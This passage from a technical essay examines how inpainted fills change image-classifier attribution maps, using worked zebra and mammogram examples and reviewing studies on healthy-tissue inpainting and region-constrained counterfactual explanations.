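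No later study seems to have repeated either benchmark with a diffusion inpainter, or on vision transformers, while changing only the fill used to make the maps. In the closest follow-up on localisation, which used the trained masker of Phang and colleagues, both inpainters raised the error with a fixed classifier. For vision transformers, the evidence comes from changing the fill used to test the maps instead. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) found that inpainting clearly changed the scores of a standard ViT-Base but had little effect on those of two transformers trained with other methods (DINO and MAE), and that one explanation method lost its lead when inpainting replaced masking.

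## Which evidence an inpainted explanation singles out

Two maps of the same photograph can mark different regions because the fill changes what the scores measure. With grey, a region's score is the drop in probability when the region goes blank. With an inpainter, it is the drop beyond what the rest of the photograph already predicts:

grey score(r) = p(c | x) − p(c | x_rest, grey)

inpainted score(r) = p(c | x) − E[ p(c | x_rest, x_r) ], with x_r drawn from p_G(x_r | x_rest)

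Subtracting one from the other cancels the original prediction:

grey score − inpainted score = E[ p(c | x_rest, x_r) ] − p(c | x_rest, grey)

The right side doesn't contain the region's original content, so the gap between the two scores depends only on how the classifier responds to the inpainter's completions and to a grey fill.

### A region the classifier needs can score near zero

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.96 for "zebra" and depends heavily on the stripes along the animal's flank. (The numbers are invented.) With the flank greyed out, the probability is 0.30, so the grey score is 0.66. The head and legs are still visible, so the inpainter redraws a striped flank in 98% of its completions, and the classifier gives those 0.96 again. In the other 2% it draws a plain brown flank, which gets 0.30. The average is

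0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.947

and the inpainted score is 0.013. On the map, the flank would look about as unimportant as the sky. Both scores are correct. The classifier needs the stripes, but the head and legs already imply them.

Zintgraf and colleagues expressed this as two conditions in 2017: a region must be relevant to the class and also hard to predict from the pixels around it. They measured scores on a logarithmic scale, as the weight of evidence:

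WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x_rest), with odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

On this scale the zebra's flank scores 5.8 with grey and 0.4 with inpainting, so the gap remains large.

Their own comparison used 10 × 10 pixel patches. They filled each patch either with the same area from other photographs, which ignores the surroundings, or with samples from a simple statistical model that used only a 2-pixel rim around the patch. In a picture of a saxophone, the first fill gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, while the second concentrated the scores more on the object. An inpainter that uses the whole photograph can predict much more, so it should lower the scores of many more regions.

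The two scores can have opposite signs. Suppose mud covers the zebra's flank, and the classifier gives the photograph only 0.70. Greying out the flank lowers this to 0.30, so the flank gets a score of 0.40 and counts as evidence for "zebra". The inpainter draws a clean flank, which raises the average to 0.947, so the flank gets a score of −0.25 and counts against "zebra". The signs differ because muddy stripes are better evidence than a blank area but worse than the clean stripes that would be expected there.

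A similar change is easier to follow in credit scoring, where every feature has a name. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) uses two kinds of replacement value to explain why one model refused the same four loan applications. With average values as replacements, the loan amount was one of the reasons for refusal, since the applicants had asked for between 6,672 and 16,122 more than average. With values predicted from similar approved applications, the amounts differed from the predicted ones by at most 123. The loan amount then disappeared from the explanations, and annual income became the main reason.

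### The freight car, the kuvasz, the tench and the birds

In Agarwal and Nguyen's photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391, while greying out much of the background lowered it to 0.003. When DeepFill filled the same regions, it completed the car in the first case and the scenery in the second, and Agarwal and Nguyen describe the drops as smaller. With DeepFill, the probability fell substantially only when the hole covered the whole car.

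Inpainting makes the background's score more believable here, but it also lowers the scores of the car's parts. Each part may get a low score because DeepFill can rebuild it from the rest, even though the classifier clearly needs a car. As Sarpong and Commey point out, occlusion measures a patch's contribution only when everything outside the patch is visible. That is also when an inpainter has the most to work from.

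An inpainter can make LIME's maps more consistent, as Agarwal and Nguyen show with a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog. When LIME greyed out superpixels, the classifier gave "kuvasz" a probability near zero in all five samples shown, and labelled four of them "paper towel". When DeepFill filled the same superpixels instead, the probability was often high, except when the dog's eye was missing. LIME-G, which uses DeepFill, marked the eye with all five random seeds, while the maps made from grey samples looked random.

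The eye's high score is less clearly justified. A dog's face nearly always has an eye in that place, so a good inpainter should draw one, and the score would then reflect only how this eye differs from other plausible eyes. But DeepFill relies heavily on copying from the rest of the picture, which is largely white fur, so it may have filled the eye region with fur. In that case the classifier was responding to a dog without an eye, which is itself an off-distribution image. With a better inpainter, the eye might well not appear in the map.

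Chang and colleagues give an example in which the evidence lies outside the object. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO-CA marked parts of the net around the fish, while Dabkowski and Gal's masker left the net out. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that FIDO-CA can isolate small areas of relevant context. That is plausible, but a preservation mask could also keep the net because, if the net is hidden, DeepFill has to fill that area, and a bad fill could lower the score for "tench". Replacing only the net with several different fills, while keeping the fish in view, would help to separate the two explanations. Fong and Vedaldi did a similar check when they blurred the spoon and the jar by hand.

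The last example compares classifiers on the same photograph of a bird. FIDO-CA marked more of the body for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and more of the head for the later VGG and ResNet. DeepFill was the inpainter for all three, so the way it fills regions is a less likely cause of the difference. The size penalty was also the same, but it may be stricter for some networks than others because their log-odds can differ in scale. Using their patches, Zintgraf and colleagues also found differences between networks. In a picture of a balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky, while VGG gave the basket much more weight than anything else.

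The four examples are illustrations, each resting on one photograph or a handful, with no count of how often the same thing happens. In measurements over many photographs, a patch outside the object changed the probability less when filled by inpainting than when filled with grey, and FIDO-CA placed less of its map outside the object's box than FIDO did with other fills. These results show that inpainting keeps maps closer to the object, but not that it picks the right part of the object, such as the eye or the head.

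### Unimportant, or restored by the inpainter?

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) decided against using an inpainting GAN for CartoonX, their method in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*. They argue that when a mask leaves out a region, it is hard to tell whether the region is unimportant or the GAN can easily restore it from a biased context. Their example is a GAN that always paints a car when the mask shows a traffic light.

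Some invented numbers show how much damage this could do. Suppose a classifier's output for "car" depends only on whether a car is visible, and is 0.95 with a car and 0.05 without one. Suppose also that a car really is present in 60% of scenes with this traffic light, but in only 20% of scenes with a given patch of sky. A preservation mask that keeps one thing and replaces the rest would get these average probabilities:

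| What the mask keeps | Grey | GAN that always adds a car to a traffic light | Perfect inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The traffic light | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| A patch of sky | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With the biased GAN, keeping the traffic light works as well as keeping the car. If the light is smaller, the optimiser will select it, and the map will attribute "car" to an object the classifier doesn't use.

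A perfect inpainter reduces this error without removing it. The traffic light still scores 0.36 higher than the sky, because it makes the inpainter more likely to add a car, which the classifier responds to. Kolek and colleagues' objection therefore covers both the GAN's bias, which better training can correct, and the correlation between objects in real scenes, which an accurate inpainter has to reproduce. Blücher and colleagues note that fills drawn independently of the visible pixels remove this correlation, which makes a causal interpretation of the scores possible.

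A sliding patch can instead undervalue the car. If the patch covers the car and leaves the traffic light visible, the car's score is 0.90 with grey, 0.36 with the perfect inpainter and zero with the biased GAN. The traffic light always scores zero, because replacing pixels that the classifier ignores doesn't change its output.

For CartoonX, Kolek and colleagues used random noise with the same average and spread as the image's values. They accepted that noise does not represent real photographs because they wanted a fill whose behaviour is easy to understand. By contrast, in *A Rate-Distortion Framework*, also from 2021, Kolek and colleagues warned that off-distribution images can corrupt an explanation, because the classifier may never have learned sensible behaviour for them. They presented inpainting GANs as a way to avoid this.

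### How well the replies hold up

In 2018, Chang and colleagues gave two arguments for inpainting. They wrote that a classifier's behaviour on off-distribution images is ill-defined, so any explanation that relies on it is unsatisfactory. They also accepted that the inpainter limits the quality of the explanation, but expected better generative models to raise that limit.

The first argument is convincing for the networks of that period, and it explains how greying out a background could almost eliminate "freight car". But its strength depends on the classifier. The ResNet-50 with the newer training procedure could ignore flat patches, so Blücher and colleagues conclude that people can't judge by eye which images a given network will handle reliably. For that network, a grey fill may give meaningful results, and it has the advantage of never redrawing what it hides.

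Inpainted images can also mislead a classifier, as the dog without an eye suggests. Blücher and colleagues describe two numbers that help detect this, the probability of the original class and the highest probability of any class. If the original class has a low probability but another class has a high one, the fill has probably pushed the classifier towards that other class. If no class has a high probability, the classifier is unsure.

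Results from later inpainters support Chang and colleagues' second argument in some cases. In a photograph of a band-aid, Lindl and colleagues' LILI, a version of LIME that uses LaMa, ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel. LIME-G did not, and neither did LIME with any of eight fixed colour rules, such as black, the average colour of the image or the median colour of its border. Lindl and colleagues explain that LIME has trouble when the replacement colour is close to the original or when a superpixel's outline reveals its content. The gradients of the classifier's output also seemed to point to the band-aid, which is some independent support for LILI's ranking, though only for one photograph.

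LaMa also redrew the rose hips from the thin rim left outside the masked regions, until Lindl and colleagues enlarged those regions. A stronger inpainter can therefore reveal evidence in one picture and restore it in another. Inpainters have also improved more on some subjects than on others. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues still had to limit their tests to classes that Stable Diffusion could draw recognisably, because it fails to capture some ImageNet classes, especially fine-grained ones.

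Better models bring the inpainted score closer to the true conditional average, so Chang and colleagues are right that the limit rises. But even the true conditional average gives a low score to anything the surroundings predict. If real zebras with that head and those legs have striped flanks 98% of the time, the flank still scores 0.013 with a perfect inpainter. Kolek and colleagues' objection therefore still applies when the goal is to find which pixels the classifier uses, though it has less force when the goal is to find what each region adds to the rest of the picture.

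### Checking a map against other fills

The ambiguity is worst for someone who has only the map. The filled images often resolve it, so an explanation should show them, together with the classifier's probability for each one. For a region that the inpainter has replaced, there are four possibilities:

| The fill in that region | Probability stays high | Probability falls |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original | The inpainter may have restored the evidence, so the region could still matter | The classifier may be reacting to small differences or flaws in the fill |
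| Clearly different | The classifier does not need the original content, given the rest of the picture | The original content mattered, or the fill added something misleading |

The zebra's flank belongs in the top left cell, so the next step is to try a fill without stripes. When there are too many pictures to inspect, a similarity measure such as LPIPS can sort them first.

One completion per region is rarely enough. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) borrows two terms from the statistics of missing data: single imputation, where the fill is always the same, and multiple imputation, where it varies at random. DeepFill can only do single imputation. Random completions give a better average, and the experimenter can also sort them by content. In the zebra example, the classifier's average zebra probability is 0.30 for completions without stripes, which shows that it depends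 on the flank. The rarity of these completions shows how predictable the stripes are. But if only 2% of completions lack stripes, the experimenter needs 149 completions for a 95% chance of getting at least one without them.

The choice of fill can greatly change a detector's output. In one case from a study of harbour seals by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, a seal was replaced with two similar-looking fills. The detector found no seal in one version and was 45% confident of a seal in the other. They used the same random seed throughout, which makes their images reproducible but doesn't show how the results vary between seeds.

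They also placed the seals from 44 photographs into 15 generated environments. The detector no longer detected the seals in only 42 of the 660 pictures (6.4%), which supports their view that it relies mainly on the animals. However, the failure rate was 31.8% for beaches, 18.2% for rocky scenes and close to zero for deserts and offices. A test using only beaches would have suggested that the background matters much more.

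Repeating an explanation with a second, quite different inpainter tests whether the result depends on the tendencies of one model. Agarwal and Nguyen's overall results hardly changed with DeepFill's second version, but that is weak evidence because the same group built both versions. LaMa was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so it is less likely to share the tendencies of a DeepFill trained on ImageNet. If the explanations made with both models mark the same region, a peculiarity of one model probably isn't the cause. It is less informative if both explanations leave a region unmarked, since both models may restore the same predictable feature.

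Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainters by how realistic and coherent their pictures looked, and had experts judge whether the edited scenes made ecological sense. These checks can catch obvious failures, such as an object that doesn't look like the boat it is supposed to be. They would not have predicted the opposite results for the two similar replacements, so the classifier's response needs checking as well.

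It also helps to compare the map with one made using a heuristic fill. If a region scores highly with both grey and an inpainter, the classifier probably uses it and the surroundings don't fully predict it. If it scores highly only with grey, either the inpainter restored it or the grey patch itself disturbed the classifier. Placing the same patch on nearby background helps to distinguish these two causes. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test, a 53 × 53 pixel grey square outside the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, so a grey score of 0.10 means little, while a score of 0.66 needs another explanation. If a region scores highly only with an inpainter, as the band-aid did, the heuristic fill may have failed to hide it.

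### How much maps change with the fill

Two maps can also differ when the fill is the same. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) trains a small network to produce masks, and different starting weights sometimes gave plausible masks that did not overlap at all. In the 2020 robustness test, LIME maps of the same photograph made with a grey fill had an average SSIM of 0.553 when only the seed changed. A grey-fill map and an inpainted map would have to differ by more than this, with an SSIM below about 0.55, for the difference to be evidence that the fill matters.

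No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made this comparison by measuring how far maps of the same photographs overlap across several inpainters and seeds. Lindl and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of how well the maps score. They used the saliency metric on 100 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best threshold for each one. Lower is better:

| Method | No expansion of the holes | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 8 pixels |
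|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (average colour) | −1.625 | – | – | – |
| LIME-G (DeepFill) | −1.637 | −1.699 | −1.647 | −1.744 |
| LILI (LaMa) | −1.766 | −1.816 | −1.733 | −1.692 |

Without expansion, DeepFill scores practically the same as average colour, and LaMa does better by 0.14. But expanding LaMa's holes from 3 to 8 pixels worsens its score by 0.12, almost as much as the gain from switching to LaMa. At 8 pixels, DeepFill scores better than LaMa. For every method, the middle half of the photographs' scores spans more than one unit, so differences of this size are uncertain. Two methods can also have the same average score while marking different superpixels.

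Blücher and colleagues found that the fill affected the classifier's response more than anything else they varied. That makes large changes in the maps likely, but it isn't a measurement of them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) shows how easily noise can be mistaken for an effect of the fill. It scores heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated images by replacing parts of each image. On the same 120 images, switching the replacement from blur to the average colour changed the ranking of the methods. With the average colour, though, a control map that marked the centre of the image scored 1.41 and occlusion scored 1.00, and the 95% intervals for both included zero.

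## Fills steered towards healthy tissue or another class

An inpainter may redraw a zebra's stripes because the head and legs imply them. Someone who hides a suspected tumour on a scan usually wants the fill to show healthy tissue, even if the surroundings suggest a tumour. The fill then has to meet a second condition, the class of the finished image:

plain fill: x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_rest)

class-conditional fill: x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_rest, y = k)

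Here y is the class of the whole image and k is the chosen class, such as "healthy". The plain fill answers the question "what would the classifier predict if it had not seen this region?" The class-conditional fill answers "what would it predict if this region looked as it does in images of class k?" The two are related:

p(x_r | x_rest) = Σ_k p(y = k | x_rest) × p(x_r | x_rest, y = k)

A plain fill is a mixture of class-conditional fills, weighted by how probable each class is given the visible pixels. In an invented example, a classifier gives a mammogram a probability of 0.90 for "mass". The mass is then masked, but the distorted tissue around it still implies a mass with probability 0.7. If the classifier outputs 0.90 when the fill contains a mass and 0.20 when it doesn't, its average output with plain fills is 0.69. The region's score is the drop from 0.90, which is 0.21. With a healthy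 fill the output is 0.20, so the region scores 0.70.

This approach suits medicine because "healthy" is a natural class for the absence of disease. ImageNet has no class for the absence of a goose, so the experimenter has to steer the fill towards another class, and the explanation depends on which one they choose.

The class can come from true labels, for example when the inpainter is trained only on scans of healthy people. The classifier then has no influence on the fill. The class can also come from the classifier's own prediction, which amounts to drawing plain fills and discarding those that the classifier doesn't label k. In that case the classifier's output affects the image used to test it.

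### Healthy tissue in place of a lesion

In *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) worked with retinal scans showing macular degeneration and brain MRI scans with lesions. They trained a variational autoencoder only on healthy images, expecting it to produce a healthy-looking reconstruction even from a scan with a lesion. They then searched for the regions that change the classifier's prediction when replaced with this reconstruction. They report that this fill gave better and more robust results than other fills, and that their method performed best of the five they compared.

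This autoencoder, unlike an inpainter, receives the whole scan x, including the lesion. The same reconstruction x̂ therefore works for every mask, as a blurred copy would, and the derivative of the mixed image with respect to the mask is exactly x − x̂. But the autoencoder can copy part of the lesion into the fill. If it also blurs healthy tissue, the classifier may react to the lost detail.

Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, used an inpainter that fills the hole using only the tissue outside it. Their images, reduced to 576 × 448 pixels, came from a public mammography database and a curated subset of it. They trained a MobileNet, a small image network, on 1,231 scans with masses and 2,000 healthy ones, and kept 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy ones for testing.

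They trained the inpainter on the healthy training scans alone. It uses partial convolutions, which ignore hidden pixels and rescale the result by the number of visible ones:

output = Wᵀ(X ⊙ M) ÷ sum(M) + b, if at least one pixel in the window is visible

X contains the values in a small window, M is 1 where a value is visible, and W and b are learned. Each layer then marks as visible every position for which it could compute a value, so the hole shrinks with each layer. Major and colleagues cut up to 400 holes of 8 × 8 pixels into each training scan, together covering at most a tenth of its area, to imitate the scattered and clustered holes that a mask optimiser makes.

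The search follows the deletion objective. Writing p for the probability of "mass" after inpainting and p₀ for the original one, it is

minimise over m: −log(1 − p) + log-odds(p) − log-odds(p₀) + 0.1 × roughness + 0.1 × size

Roughness is the total variation of the mask, and size is the overlap of the replaced region with the breast. If the fill lowers the probability of disease from 0.9 to 0.2, the terms before the two penalties fall from 2.30 to −3.36. Major and colleagues describe the class c in their score terms as pathological, but minimising the printed terms would then raise the probability of disease. The printed formula works if c means "healthy", so the version above uses that reading. The optimisation takes 100 steps per scan and ends with a threshold of 0.5.

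### How close the masks came to the masses

Major and colleagues compared their masks with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and with a map of the classifier's plain gradients. Those maps cover the whole scan, so the team kept only the top 50%, 25% or 10% of each. The Hausdorff distance, given here in pixels, is the largest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other. Lower values are better.

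| Method | Share of the breast marked | Distance between centres | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy inpainting | 2% | 137 | 227 |
| CAM, top 50% | 43% | 200 | 359 |
| CAM, top 25% | 24% | 182 | 309 |
| CAM, top 10% | 10% | 144 | 232 |
| Gradients, top 50% | 50% | 164 | 371 |
| Gradients, top 25% | 25% | 163 | 350 |
| Gradients, top 10% | 10% | 166 | 329 |

The inpainting masks came closest to the masses on both measures, but their distance of 137 pixels is still almost a fifth of the scan's diagonal. CAM improved steadily as its region shrank and was only 7 pixels worse at 10%, so a comparison at 2% might have removed the gap.

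Without the penalties, the masks became scattered and the distances rose to 163 and 328 pixels, about the same as for the gradient maps. Major and colleagues did not run their search with blur or noise, because they consider such fills unsuitable for medical images. The comparison therefore shows how the whole method performs but not how much the healthy fill contributes.

In *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis*, the same group (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) replaced the slow search with a network that predicts the mask in a single run. They trained the network with healthy fills, and it produced 75 mammogram maps per second. The maps matched 45% of the annotated masses on average, compared with at most 28% for Grad-CAM and 30% for gradients. The group set the threshold for a match at an intersection over union of 0.125, far below the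 usual 0.5, because they expected a good classifier to focus on the edges of a mass and the tissue around it.

The average Hausdorff distance was 188 pixels, but this isn't comparable with the 227 in the earlier paper. Both papers describe the same test scans and type of classifier, yet the distance for the top half of the gradient map fell from 371 pixels in the earlier paper to 241 in this one, so something else in the procedure must have changed. Lenis and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays of people with and without tuberculosis. The maps covered only 6% of each image, but these X-rays have no outlines of the diseased areas, so nobody can tell whether the maps were in the right place.

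### When disease remains in the filled image

Both mammography papers test the inpainter with the classifier's AUC, the chance that a random scan with a mass gets a higher score than a random healthy scan. If the fill removed everything the classifier uses to recognise scans with a mass, the AUC should fall close to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

| Where the inpainter filled holes | Major and colleagues | Lenis and colleagues |
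|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Healthy scans | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Masses | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The middle row is a useful control because it shows that inpainting healthy tissue hardly affects the classifier. Major and colleagues take the lower figure for masses as a sign that the inpainter works correctly. But the classifier still separated the two groups almost as well as before, so most of what it relied on remained in the images.

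One possible reason is that the inpainter drew diseased tissue back in. Because it was trained on healthy scans, it never learned what a mass looks like, but it still has to match the visible pixels. If a hole covers only the middle of a mass, the inpainter may continue the surrounding dense tissue across the hole, much as LaMa rebuilt the rose hips. The random holes in this test may also have left parts of the masses visible.

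The classifier may also use evidence outside the masses. The scans with masses came from the curated subset and the healthy ones from the original database, so any difference in how the two collections were processed would help the classifier separate them. No fill inside a mass could remove that difference. It might also explain why the masks were so far from the masses. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey of brain-imaging studies, notes more generally that when a map looks implausible, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

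Redrawn disease makes a lesion look less important than it is. In the invented mammogram example, if a fraction r of the fills contain a mass, the region's score is

0.90 − [ r × 0.90 + (1 − r) × 0.20 ] = 0.70 × (1 − r)

If the inpainter redraws the mass half the time, the score falls by half, and a deletion mask then has to grow, as in the goose example.

Redrawing can also affect which part of a lesion the mask marks. Major and colleagues found that their masks tended to follow the edges of masses, which they consider reasonable because the edge distinguishes a mass from other tissue. However, the inpainter can extend healthy tissue into a hole at the edge, while a hole in the middle has no healthy tissue next to it. The masks may therefore follow the edges because the inpainter can change the image there, as well as because the classifier finds its evidence there. A radiologist or a separate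 lesion detector could check whether the filled scans still show a mass.

### Repainting a fixed region towards another class

A counterfactual explanation changes an image so that the classifier predicts another class. Earlier diffusion methods were free to alter the whole picture. In one example from Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, a method turned a "jay" into a "bulbul" by changing the bird's head and feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody could say which change mattered. Sobieski and colleagues therefore fix a region in advance and leave all other pixels as they were. With 1 meaning kept, they want to sample from

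p(x′ | the classifier labels x′ as k, m ⊙ x′ = m ⊙ x)

The region can come from a user, a segmentation model or an attribution map. The default map comes from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. The map's highest values are scattered, so the method divides the image into square cells, sums the absolute values in each, and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image.

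To repaint the region they use a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models. Instead of pure noise, this bridge starts from the photograph with noise only in the hole, and its training consisted of turning such damaged images into complete ones. The classifier therefore has the real surroundings in view at every step. The method, called RCSB, works as follows:

1. Mix the original content of the hole with noise z, so that it contains (1 − τ)x + τz. With τ = 0.6, it is 40% original and 60% noise.
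2. Have the bridge predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Run the classifier on this prediction and compute the gradient of the log-probability of class k with respect to the noisy image.
4. Smooth the gradient over successive steps with Adam, and divide it by the length of the first gradient.
5. Add the result, multiplied by a guidance strength, to the noisy image, and move the image part of the way towards the predicted one.
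6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, usually for 100 steps in total, and check whether the classifier now predicts k.

A simpler version that ran the classifier on the noisy image itself did badly, because classifiers aren't trained on such images. Sobieski and colleagues measured each improvement by the FID between the repainted images and the originals, using about 2,000 photographs of zebras and sorrels (chestnut-coloured horses). Running the classifier on the predicted image lowered the FID from 46.4 to 27.5. Adam lowered it to 23.1, dividing by the first gradient to 20.2, and keeping some of the original content to 16.1.

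The last of these steps makes the fill depend on the hidden pixels it replaces, since RCSB with τ = 0.6 starts from a faint copy of them. This suits a counterfactual, which should stay close to the original, but makes the method unsuitable for estimating what the classifier would predict without seeing the region.

### What the region constraint achieved

The main tests used ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The task was to turn zebras into sorrels, cheetahs into cougars and Egyptian cats into Persian cats, and the reverse. Besides realism, Sobieski and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class, and COUT, which rewards changes concentrated in a few pixels. To compute COUT, the experimenter copies the repainted pixels into the original, starting with those that changed most:

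COUT = average probability of the target class − average probability of the original class

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the first few pixels are enough to change the prediction.

On zebras and sorrels, RCSB with a region covering 10% of the image had an FID of 8.0, while the best rival had 33.1. Its COUT was 0.74, while all five rivals scored below zero, and its flip rate was 94.7%, compared with 88.0% for the best rival on that measure. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that keeping most of the original pixels can make the FID misleadingly low. RCSB still did better, with 16.2 against 43.9, on a variant that reduces this problem by comparing repainted images with the originals of other photographs. Most of the rivals' figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in the test procedure may account for some of the gap.

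The comparison of different regions in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* says more about what such an explanation can show. The table gives the flip rates:

| Region that RCSB may repaint | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of the attribution map | 94.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Top 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
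| Top 30% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Outline of the animal, up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shapes, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shapes, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Random shapes worked almost as well as regions chosen for their importance. Sobieski and colleagues also tried ten other attribution methods for choosing the region, on zebras and sorrels. With 20% of the image to repaint, the flip rate was 86.0% for regions from occlusion and 87.1% for those from Grad-CAM, compared with 87.6% for random shapes of the same size or smaller. A flipped prediction is therefore very weak evidence that the region contained what the classifier had relied on.

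Sobieski and colleagues observe that, within a random shape, RCSB mostly repaints the parts that overlap with relevant features and leaves sky and background nearly unchanged. This is a fair defence of the pictures, since the location of the changes can be informative even when the flip isn't. But the reader therefore has to inspect what changed inside the region and can't rely on its outline.

### Changing the score without finding the original evidence

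The main risk of guidance by the classifier is that it can introduce any feature that raises the target class's score, whether or not the original prediction depended on that feature. In an invented example, a classifier's log-odds for "lemon" over "orange" are 3, all from the fruit's pointed ends. Yellow contributes nothing, but a deep orange colour subtracts 5. Repainting the lemons orange therefore lowers the log-odds to −2 and changes the label. The counterfactual correctly shows that colour can change the prediction, but the pointed ends were the only evidence for "lemon" in the original photograph.

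In the lemon example from Sobieski and colleagues, making the lemons more orange changed the label, as a person would expect. But this doesn't show why the classifier labelled the original image "lemon". Filling the same region without guidance would help answer that, because it removes the original content without adding evidence for a chosen class.

Any one of several changes can also be enough to alter the prediction. The classifier relabelled a cat as a tiger when RCSB gave either its paws or its snout a tiger's colouring. In a picture of cucumbers, turning just one into a zucchini could sway the prediction. Sobieski and colleagues warn that a change may work only in combination with features already in the picture, so a new red eye, for example, might matter only on a bird with certain feathers. A shortcut outside the region can go unnoticed because the method leaves that part of the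 picture unchanged.

A worse case is a fill that changes the classifier's output but hardly alters the content, as in an adversarial attack. The conditional formula itself allows this. Suppose 10,000 plausible fills for a hole in a zebra include one that shows a sorrel and five that show zebras the classifier mislabels as "sorrel". Keeping only the fills labelled "sorrel" leaves six, five of which are zebras, so even a perfect inpainter would mostly return fills that the classifier mislabels.

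Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured how often counterfactuals avoid this problem. They trained a second classifier from scratch to imitate the one under study, and counted a counterfactual as valid only if both classifiers assigned it to the target class. A change that exploits a quirk in one network's weights should usually fail with the other. The task in their test was to judge the brightness of a small square, but in 98% of the training images the brightness of the background also indicated the correct answer.

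| Method | Changes limited by a mask | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | 0.0% |
| DiME | No | 6.0% |
| FastDiME | Yes | 6.5% |
| Bender and Morik's method | No | 17.5% |
| SCE | – | 36.0% |

ACE finds its mask by attacking the classifier through a diffusion model and marking the pixels that changed most, then repaints those pixels with RePaint. FastDiME updates its mask as it generates the image. In this test, limiting changes to a mask did not make them valid. But the measure also counts an image as a failure if it doesn't change the first classifier's prediction, so ACE's 0.0% doesn't mean that every image was adversarial. A classifier that relies on the whole background is also a hard case for a method that can change only part of the image. The test didn't include RCSB.

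Bender and Morik don't use the classifier's gradients. They edit a compressed description of the image and decode it with a diffusion model. This produces about 64 counterfactuals per second, compared with about 0.02 for SCE. Their share of valid counterfactuals was still only half of SCE's, so removing the gradients doesn't solve the problem.

Another remedy is to guide the diffusion model with a second classifier that is robust to adversarial changes. The thesis *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology* combines such a classifier with an ordinary one to add or remove lesions in retinal images. Specialists could not distinguish the results from real images. The second classifier makes meaningless changes less likely, but some changes may then reflect the evidence it uses rather than the evidence used by the classifier under study.

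### Restricting the region in newer work

The choice of generator matters even when the mask is fixed. Sobieski and colleagues used a bridge trained on the same data as the classifier because Stable Diffusion, trained on about 5 billion images, might draw features absent from an ImageNet classifier's training data. With their guidance added, RePaint changed the prediction in at least 99% of images on all three tasks, but its FID on zebras and sorrels was 63.8 and it needed 24 times as many generator passes as the bridge. The guidance can thus change the label even when the fill is less realistic.

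In their seal study, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues guided the fill with text rather than with the detector, so the fill could not exploit the detector's weaknesses in the same way.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) also change only a restricted region, but without a generator. They argue that a generated counterfactual mixes the classifier's evidence with what the generator has learned about how images look. Their method starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan labelled diseased. It takes the pixel values from a small region of that scan that is enough for the "diseased" label, then gradually shifts the pixels inside a rectangle on the healthy scan towards those values until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. A doctor can choose where the rectangle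 goes.

They tested it on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 pictures of skin lesions, comparing it with a GAN and a diffusion model that could both change the whole image. Their best version changed the label of 85% of the MRI slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original, and 67% of the skin pictures within a distance of 0.48. When larger changes were allowed, the GAN and the diffusion model succeeded more often on the skin pictures. The GAN also turned very different scans into nearly identical ones, which supports the concern about generators.

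A limit on distance favours a method that edits one rectangle over methods that redraw the whole image, and Kelly and colleagues did not include a diffusion model restricted to the same region. Their method also returns to a heuristic fill. To find the pixels that are enough for a "diseased" label, it covers the rest of the scan with a constant, usually zero, so the result depends on how the classifier responds to off-distribution images. The method does not require the edited scan to look medically plausible, because it aims to expose any small change that the classifier labels as disease. A successful edit may therefore reveal a weakness in the classifier without showing which features of a real tumour it relies on.

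## Using inpainted images to test attribution maps

An inpainter can also test an attribution map from another method, such as one that uses the classifier's gradients. Cohen and colleagues count about 10 inpainting steps to test a finished map, compared with at least 300 to make one with an inpainter.

Removing pixels in order of their scores also requires a fill, and the choice of fill can affect which attribution method appears best.

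### The fill can change the ranking

Experimenters can remove the highest-scored pixels first, as in the deletion metric, or the lowest-scored pixels first. In the first case, a smaller area under the curve is better. In the second, the probability should stay high if the map is good, so a larger area is better.

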